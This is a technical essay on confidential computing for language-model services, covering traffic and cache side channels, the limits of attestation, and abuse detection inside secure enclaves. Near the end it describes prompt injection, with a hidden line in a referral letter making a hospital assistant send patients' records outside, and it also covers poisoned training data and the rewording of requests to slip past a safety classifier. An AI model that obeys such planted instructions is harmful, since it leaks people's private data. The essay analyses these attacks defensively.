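Chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS adds a fixed number of bytes to what it encrypts, so the size of a packet reveals the length of the text inside. If "no" and "malignant" are single tokens, their packets differ by seven bytes. Anyone on the route can see packet sizes, including an internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network. A TEE doesn't help, because it doesn't change the size of the packets.

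*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored roughly 98% or higher on a measure that rewards catching targets without false alarms, where 100% means no errors.

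They also estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, the classifier could catch 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. The test used only 11,716 unrelated questions, which is too few to confirm such a low false alarm rate. Catching 20% of such rare conversations produces one correct alarm per 50,000 conversations, so even one false alarm per 50,000 would make half the alarms wrong. The experiment also covered only one topic.

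Several providers have since hidden the sizes by adding random text to each streamed piece. According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for models hosted on Azure. Cloudflare had already added padding after an earlier attack that reconstructed answers from token lengths. As of November 2025, some providers had declined to act and others hadn't replied.

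| Defence | Model tested | Classifier's score before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes with every piece of text |
| Sending five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks |
| Adding fake packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The score fell by less than five points in each case, yet Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) calls the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. Its other results mostly support that claim. For four models that scored between 90 and 94% without added padding, an attacker trying to catch 10% of the rare target conversations would find that only about one or two alarms in 100 were correct. That makes it hard to search a whole country's traffic for a topic. Someone who watches one suspect for months could combine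 many weak signals, which the experiment didn't test.

Timing can also reveal text. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Predictable text arrives in bursts because more guesses are right. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used this timing to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. The success rate ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of speculative decoding, against 2% for random guessing. For one version, it fell to 24% when the model chose its words more randomly.

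In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues showed that encrypted traffic from ordinary server software still reveals information about models and prompts. From this traffic, they identified the model, out of ten, 97.7% of the time and the kind of prompt, out of six, 76.7% of the time. They used only ten different prompts of each kind, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise particular prompts. They ran the models on their own H100s, so the results don't show how well commercial providers' padding works. A hospital that sets up its own confidential server would need to add padding itself.

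### Defences and their cost

The most complete fix for table lookups is to use memory in the same way for every input. In the four-word example, the tokeniser could read all four entries and keep the one it needs, so the operator would see A, B, C and D for every word. Reading all 128,256 entries of Llama 3.2's table for each lookup would be slow, so programmers use a data-oblivious map, a table designed so that different lookups produce indistinguishable patterns of memory use.

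Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary in such a map. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds. A long patient file might need 100,000 lookups, because the tokeniser tries several fragments for each token it keeps. At five microseconds each, they would take half a second. For a one-page letter, the delay would be too short to notice. Limiting entries to 32 bytes saves memory, and in a large sample of Wikipedia text it would have missed fewer than two tokens in 100,000.

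This protects only the prompt. The table that turns answers back into text needs the same treatment, as does any other table that stays in CPU memory. A service could also let the user's device convert text to tokens and back, so that the server never performs these lookups. That would work for published vocabularies, but a developer might refuse to share a secret one.

Scrambling the table's layout takes less computation but gives weaker protection. Hugging Face's tokeniser library randomises the layout of its output table each time the program starts. But the layout stays fixed while the program runs, and Weiss and colleagues learned it by having the server generate text and recording the cache activity. A similar attack could probably defeat a scrambled input table on any server that accepts the attacker's prompts.

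A monitor inside the guest could look for signs of surveillance, such as an unusual number of page faults, which occur when a program reaches a blocked page. TDXRay's six-hour search for the table should be easy to spot because it made the server about ten times slower, and it happens before any real user's prompt leaks. SparSEEty would be harder to catch. Hornetz and colleagues also describe a technique that causes no page faults and uses a processor sleep instruction to detect when the guest uses a chosen address.

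Padding response times against timing attacks has to cover the whole answer. If the opening of a prompt is already in the KV cache, the reply starts sooner, which helps other users guess what people have typed. A provider might hold back the first token to hide this, but according to *Mirage* (2026), the model keeps generating tokens during the wait, so the next few arrive in a burst that reveals the delay. Mirage is a proposed defence that also adjusts the timing of later tokens. To save time, it delays only requests that look like probing, but it has to slow them to near the slowest normal response because lower-overhead versions still left a detectable difference.

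Chipmakers could block some of these attacks. TDX could add a setting that stops the hypervisor from blocking a guest's pages, a feature many guests don't need because they never move between servers. The processor could also label each cache line with the number of its owner's encryption key. The cache could then hold host and guest data side by side, and a host's read would no longer disturb the guest's line. Hornetz and colleagues propose both changes but haven't tested either. The second would need new chips.

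### Why Intel and AMD leave this to programmers

In its reply to the TDXRay paper, Intel described the attack as using "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and left the fix to software inside the guest. AMD responded on 12 May 2026, although the researchers had tested only Intel chips. It said the techniques were already known, fell outside SEV-SNP's threat model and revealed no new vulnerability in its products. AMD also advised programmers to use constant-time algorithms, which take the same time regardless of the secret's value, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

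The advice is sound, and a careful developer can follow it when writing a tokeniser. But most developers install a standard library, and the standard libraries use ordinary tables. A hospital could rent a genuine TDX machine, check its report and run popular software, and still expose every prompt to a hostile hypervisor. Intel would not regard its product as broken. In November 2025 the researchers told Intel and several large AI companies, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, about the attack. A customer should ask whether its provider has replaced the tokeniser since then.

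TDXRay runs as an extra module in the host's operating system, so the locked-down host software on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers at Google would be a second barrier to it, which ordinary confidential virtual machines lack.

### Do large GPU services leak in the same way?

Nobody appears to have published an attack in which a cloud operator recovers prompts by watching a confidential GPU serve many users at once. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation among the open problems for confidential computing.

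Such an attack would probably be difficult. The hypervisor can't block pages in the GPU's protected memory as it can on the CPU. Most of the calculation uses the same weights for every token, and a busy server processes tokens from dozens of users in the same step.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken that argument because the text determines which groups of weights (experts) they use for each token. Jo and colleagues cite attacks in which one user exploited this routing to steal tokens from other users in the same batch, so sharing a batch doesn't automatically protect users. If a server keeps some experts in CPU memory because the GPU is too small, the hypervisor might see which ones it fetches, much as it sees which neurons PowerInfer uses.

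The IBM team's study of the H100 found that the host can also see some of a confidential GPU's activity. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between GPUs that use the same host memory. Signals about how busy a machine is, or how much memory a job uses, reveal much less than the text of a prompt, but the first attacks on CPUs also began with crude measurements.

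Researchers could test this directly by running a mixture-of-experts model on a confidential Blackwell server, with an input-independent tokeniser and padded answers so that the known leaks don't affect the result. The attacker would control the host and record page faults, the size and timing of transfers to the GPU, and power use. For each trial, the attacker would pick two prompts of equal length, and the server would receive one of them at random along with ordinary traffic from other users. The attacker would then try to identify which prompt was sent, which random guessing would get right half the time.

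Repeating this test with 1, 8, 32 and 128 simultaneous requests would show whether batching hides individual users. If the attacker did no better than guessing even with a single request, operators would have little to gain from watching the GPU with these methods. If the attacker succeeded only when a request ran alone, a provider could easily fix the problem by always running sensitive prompts alongside other requests.

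## What attestation and enclaves do not cover

Even if the hardware had no flaws and leaked nothing, a hospital would learn from an attestation report only that a genuine chip with a known firmware version started a guest, and that the guest's initial contents had a particular hash. It wouldn't learn what the software does with a patient's letter, whether somebody has broken into the guest since it started, or which building the chip is in.

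### A server that passes every check

Suppose a company offers hospitals a language model on a server with Intel TDX and a confidential GPU. An engineer who wants to investigate bad answers adds a few lines that send a copy of each prompt to a logging service on the internet. The company builds the new image and publishes its hash as the reference value. A hospital then connects:

1. The hospital sends a random number and finds it in the guest's report, so the report is fresh.
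2. The signature on the report leads to Intel's root key, so the chip is genuine.
3. The firmware is current and debugging is off.
4. The measurement matches the reference value, because the company calculated that value from the image with the logging lines in it.
5. The GPU's report matches NVIDIA's reference values.
6. The hospital encrypts the letter with the guest's key and sends it. The guest decrypts it, returns a summary and sends a copy of the letter to the log.

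All the protections worked. The cloud operator saw only ciphertext, but anyone with a login to the logging service can read the letter.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting data owners audit how their data moves through the program, so that they can confirm the program doesn't save, copy or log anything. Without that, customers have to trust the model's owner as well as the hardware. An auditor who read the source code would probably notice the engineer's lines. Spotting them would be much harder if the guest downloaded its settings, including the log's address, after starting, because the hash doesn't cover those settings.

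A firewall rule inside the measured image is easier to check than the whole model server, because the hospital has to read only the rule and any code that could change it. If the rule lets the guest connect only to the hospital and the key broker, the copy never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such lists of permitted connections can be too broad, or go out of date as the program changes.

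### How much of the software a report covers

Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg (2024), in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, divide attestation into levels. At the lowest useful level, the customer verifies only that the chip is genuine and up to date. The host then can't read the guest, but the customer doesn't know what software is at the other end of the encrypted connection. Higher levels add the guest's firmware, then its kernel, then the rest of the operating system and the applications. Even a customer who verifies all of these is only as safe as they would be on a trusted, dedicated server, and must still keep the running software secure.

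In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined confidential virtual machines from Microsoft, Amazon and Google and found that none let customers verify everything they had to trust.

| Service in early 2025 | Firmware that starts the guest | Guest's operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Azure with SEV-SNP | Closed source, so customers can't reproduce its hash | A closed Azure component measures it |
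| AWS with SEV-SNP | Open source, so customers can reproduce its hash | Nothing inside the guest measures it, and an Amazon tool modifies the image before launch |
| Google Cloud with SEV-SNP | Closed source; customers compare its hash with Google's value | Only a Google-managed component can measure it |
| Google Cloud with TDX | Closed source; customers compare its hash with Google's value | Google's closed firmware measures it |

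Azure's guests also couldn't ask the chip for a new report. Azure's software requested one at startup and stored it, so a customer couldn't put a random number in the hardware's report.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that such services are, strictly speaking, superfluous, since the customer still has to trust the cloud company. That seems too harsh, because exploiting the gaps would require putting hostile code into the company's own firmware or tools, which is much harder for a rogue employee than copying an ordinary guest's memory. The gaps matter far more if the company itself is the threat. Eisoldt and colleagues also point out that some customers don't fear the cloud company at all. Banks that pool data to find money laundering, for example, may mainly want to hide it from each other.

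ANSSI reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, finding that no current cloud offering for confidential virtual machines let customers verify every step of startup. Suzaki (2026), of Japan's Institute of Information Security, compared several clouds and reported in February that all their attestation reports proved the use of a confidential-computing processor but did not show whether the storage was encrypted.

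ANSSI is even more sceptical about ready-made "confidential services" that many customers share. It says users can never meaningfully attest these services and should treat them as cautiously as the ordinary versions. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is at least a partial exception, because users' phones check each server against a public log.

### What happens after startup

The chip calculates the launch measurement once. If an intruder breaks into the guest an hour later, a new report will still contain the original hash. TDX has registers for later events, but software in the guest has to fill them in, and an intruder who controls that software can omit the break-in. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, by an engineer who worked on firmware transparency at Google, warns customers not to assume that a machine is in the same state five minutes after its report.

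Software also changes for ordinary reasons. Many cloud services run under Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how an administrator's rule can add an extra container beside the one a customer approved, without the customer seeing it. In the paper's prototype for SEV-SNP, small monitoring programs in the guest's Linux kernel record later changes. Each customer chooses what to record about its own work and gets signed evidence it can check.

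The launch measurement covers these monitoring programs, so customers can verify that they started, but Galanou and colleagues still rely on the kernel to protect the programs. Their approach should therefore work well against a meddling administrator or neighbouring customer, but an intruder who took over the kernel could probably falsify the records.

An attestation report doesn't give the chip's location. AMD lets a cloud company's chips sign reports with a key that identifies the company, and Amazon's SEV-SNP machines do this, but the key doesn't show which country a server is in. A hospital that must keep its records in the EU still needs a contract and an audit.

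### Which hashes are acceptable

Many machines record their startup in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, or in software that imitates one. Each component measures the next one before it runs. The TPM hashes that measurement together with a register's current value and stores the result in the register. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they started.

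Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gives an example of how quickly the valid values multiply. A company with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three startup disk images has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations for one hardware model, and 360 for five models. Any update adds more. Some components also start in varying order, so identical machines can end up with different values.

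As of April 2026 there was no public register of known-good values. Standards for publishing them exist, but few manufacturers publish any. Intel keeps some of its measurement methods under non-disclosure agreements, and Dell adds data in an undocumented format. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes values for each firmware release on some of its own systems, but only those that don't vary between machines.

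Most organisations make their own list of expected values by recording those of a machine they believe is clean. If somebody had already tampered with that machine, the tampered values would become the standard.

A more flexible method uses the TPM's event log, which lists each component that started. The checker recalculates the hashes from the log. If the result matches the signed registers, the list of measurements is authentic, and the checker can apply rules such as "the kernel must come from this supplier". A firmware update changes one entry instead of invalidating the whole value. But the hashes don't cover the log's event descriptions, so an attacker can alter those without detection.

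Organisations can also accept any set of values that their security team has signed. This makes updates much easier, but anyone who stole the signing key could approve a malicious image.

According to Unmitigated Risk, an exact match is practical only for designs like Nitro Enclaves, where the same image always produces the same measurement. An AI service could come close to that by running only a model server in its guest.

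Closed firmware remains a problem even with a perfect list of expected measurements. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, customers can check their VM's firmware measurements against values that Google has signed. A match shows that the machine runs the firmware Google released, but not what that firmware does. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) argues that customers who don't want to trust the cloud company blindly need open formats and, preferably, open-source firmware.

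### Who runs the check

Customers can have a verification service such as Intel Trust Authority do all the checking of attestation evidence, as Bartock and colleagues did in their prototype. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* also lists Google's own service and a checker that the customer builds. Evidence about the boot loader and kernel comes from a software TPM that Google manages, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. A customer who chose Google's service could therefore depend on Google to write the firmware, sign its expected values, record how the kernel started and judge the result.

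The key broker relies on the verification service's verdict, so a dishonest or hacked service could approve any machine without forging a chip's signature. Azure runs its service in an SGX enclave so that customers can attest it too. But the code is closed, and when Eisoldt and colleagues examined the service, only Microsoft could supply the expected hash.

According to Cohere's *Security Model*, customers of its language model service, which runs in TEEs, still have to trust the CPU and GPU makers, Intel Trust Authority, the process that builds the software, and their own computers. The document also says that some of the platform's firmware is closed. Intel offers an optional service for checking its verification service, but customers who use it are still relying on Intel to check itself. If the server had an AMD processor, the company checking the chip would at least be different from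 the company that made it.

A customer who builds a checker avoids this dependence but takes on work that ANSSI calls tedious and error-prone. Moving the checker and keys outside the cloud also adds a way for the service to fail, because the guest may be unable to get its keys if either company or the connection between them goes down.

### Attacks through the front door

An AI service has to accept outside requests, and the hardware doesn't filter out harmful ones. NVIDIA says its confidential container design doesn't cover application vulnerabilities, so a bug in the model server can still let an attacker into the guest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about programs that make outgoing connections, because the host can pose as the other end and send a reply that exploits a flaw in, for example, the guest's DNS software.

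Prompt injection doesn't need a bug of this kind. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model may follow them because it can't reliably tell them apart from its user's instructions. In the EchoLeak attack of 2025, which Forough and colleagues cite, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. If a hospital's assistant had the same weakness, a hidden line in a referral letter could make it send other patients' records to an outside address. The measurement would still be correct, because the attacker would have changed only the data.

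Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other programs, give data more ways to leave the TEE. If the hospital's agent looks up a drug in an outside database and includes the patient's name and diagnosis in the query, the database's owner can read them, and the TEE has no control over what happens to them next. Attesting the database would confirm which program is running it but not whether its answers are true. Agents can also pass tasks to other agents. Forough and colleagues point out that attesting every agent in the chain would show what code each one runs, but not whether the last one did what the user asked for.

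Forough and colleagues also cite a test in which more than 75% of malicious commands ran successfully on agents with no barrier between them and the rest of the system. A TEE wouldn't supply that barrier, because it keeps the host out and the harmful command is already inside. The agent needs a separate, restricted space for running commands and a short list of tools it may use. A research system called Omega uses attestation to let only approved agents use tools. This would stop an impostor, but an approved agent that has read a letter containing malicious instructions would still pass attestation.

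Some models are harmful before they reach the TEE. If somebody corrupted a model's training data to make the model give bad advice about one drug, the chip would still measure and run the model correctly. Customers need records of how the developer trained the model and tests of its behaviour.

A paying customer can also imitate a model without copying its weights, by sending it many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list resistance to such reverse engineering among the model owner's requirements, but encrypted memory doesn't help, because the service has to give customers the answers. The usual defences are to limit how much each account can ask and to look for suspicious patterns of use. Stolen accounts also remain a problem, and ANSSI says that confidential computing does nothing about weak passwords.

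The hardware doesn't keep the service running either. The operator can still turn the guest off, and outsiders can flood it with requests.

### An intruder the operator can't see

In an ordinary cloud, a security team can inspect a virtual machine from outside by having the hypervisor read its memory and look for signs of a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder by changing what the operating system reports. Researchers proposed this method in 2003. It does not work on a confidential virtual machine, which blocks the hypervisor from reading its memory. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw is therefore hidden from the hypervisor along with the workload's data.

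*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes restoring inspection of guest memory on Arm's design by putting the scanner in the Realm Management Monitor, the trusted firmware that keeps Arm's confidential guests apart. The monitor can already read a guest's memory, and neither the hypervisor nor the guest can change the monitor. It scans while the guest is paused, encrypts the result, and gives it to the hypervisor to pass on to the guest's owner.

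The team tested RealmEye against Diamorphine, a real rootkit that hides running programs. Diamorphine changes the table that Linux uses to route requests from programs, so a request for a list of files and running programs comes back with some entries missing. RealmEye reads the kernel's own list of running programs without going through that table, and in the test it found the hidden program. It then checked the table and found both entries that Diamorphine had changed. A rootkit that also removed its program from the kernel's list could escape the first check, though perhaps not the second.

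RealmEye also addresses an attack specific to confidential computing, in which a hostile hypervisor could warn an intruder inside the guest before each scan so that the intruder's rootkit could briefly restore everything to normal. To prevent this, RealmEye has a mode in which the monitor picks the scan times itself and doesn't tell the hypervisor. An earlier system for AMD's SEV-SNP, called 00SEVen, runs its scanner inside the guest at the highest privilege level, but its scan requests pass through the hypervisor, which could warn the intruder. Qu and colleagues know of no public equivalent for Intel's TDX.

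All of this is still a long way from use. Qu and colleagues ran RealmEye on a simulator because nobody yet sells hardware with Arm's design. Listing 50 programs took about 1.2 million simulated cycles and checking the table took 192 million, but the simulator didn't model the processor's caches, so the time on a real chip is unknown. The prototype also used an encryption key written into the code.

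RealmEye lets a guest's owner read any part of the guest's memory, including users' prompts. A hospital that owns its guest would welcome this access, but the access could create a new problem for a company that runs an AI service in its guest and promises users that its staff can't read their prompts. The company could keep that promise only if the monitor's firmware limited the scanner to a few fixed checks that return no text.

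### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

AI companies normally scan conversations automatically for signs that people are using their models to write malware, plan violence or run frauds, and have staff read some of the suspicious ones. A company that can't read prompts loses the staff review. Cohere says that neither its operators nor its support staff can read customers' prompts, but it doesn't explain in its security model how it would notice abuse. That may be acceptable for business customers with dedicated servers and signed contracts, but less so for a chatbot that is open to everyone.

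The obvious substitute, which OpenAI's roadmap also points towards, is to run the scan inside the TEE. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests, would read each prompt in protected memory and block any that are harmful. The company could count the blocked requests without seeing any text.

False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 10,090 alarms a day, only 90 of them correct. Staff who could read the flagged conversations would clear most of them quickly. If staff cannot read them, the service has to refuse thousands of innocent users or set the classifier to catch fewer dangerous conversations. A larger model inside the TEE could check the flagged conversations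 again with some extra computation, and a user who felt wrongly refused could choose to send the conversation to the company.

If a company lets conversations flagged by a classifier leave the TEE for human review, users' privacy depends on what the classifier flags. A later version could flag journalists' sources or political opinions as easily as malware. Attestation can confirm that the service runs a particular version, but outsiders have to be able to test that version to know what it flags. Criminals could then test it too and reword their requests until the classifier no longer flagged them.

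The scan also covers too little at a time to catch misuse spread over many requests. Someone can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions, or copy a model by sending thousands of ordinary ones through its public interface. To detect either, a service has to link requests across days and accounts. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to prevent this by deleting each request afterwards and hiding who sent it. A classifier there could refuse a request, but Apple couldn't use it to identify and ban the sender.

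As a compromise, the TEE could keep a small running score for each account and store no text. It would release only the decision to suspend an account, under rules that the company publishes and can't change without changing the measurement. The company would still learn who was suspended for suspected misuse, but not what they wrote. It could publish the number of suspensions and the share it reversed on appeal, so outsiders could judge whether the rules were too strict.
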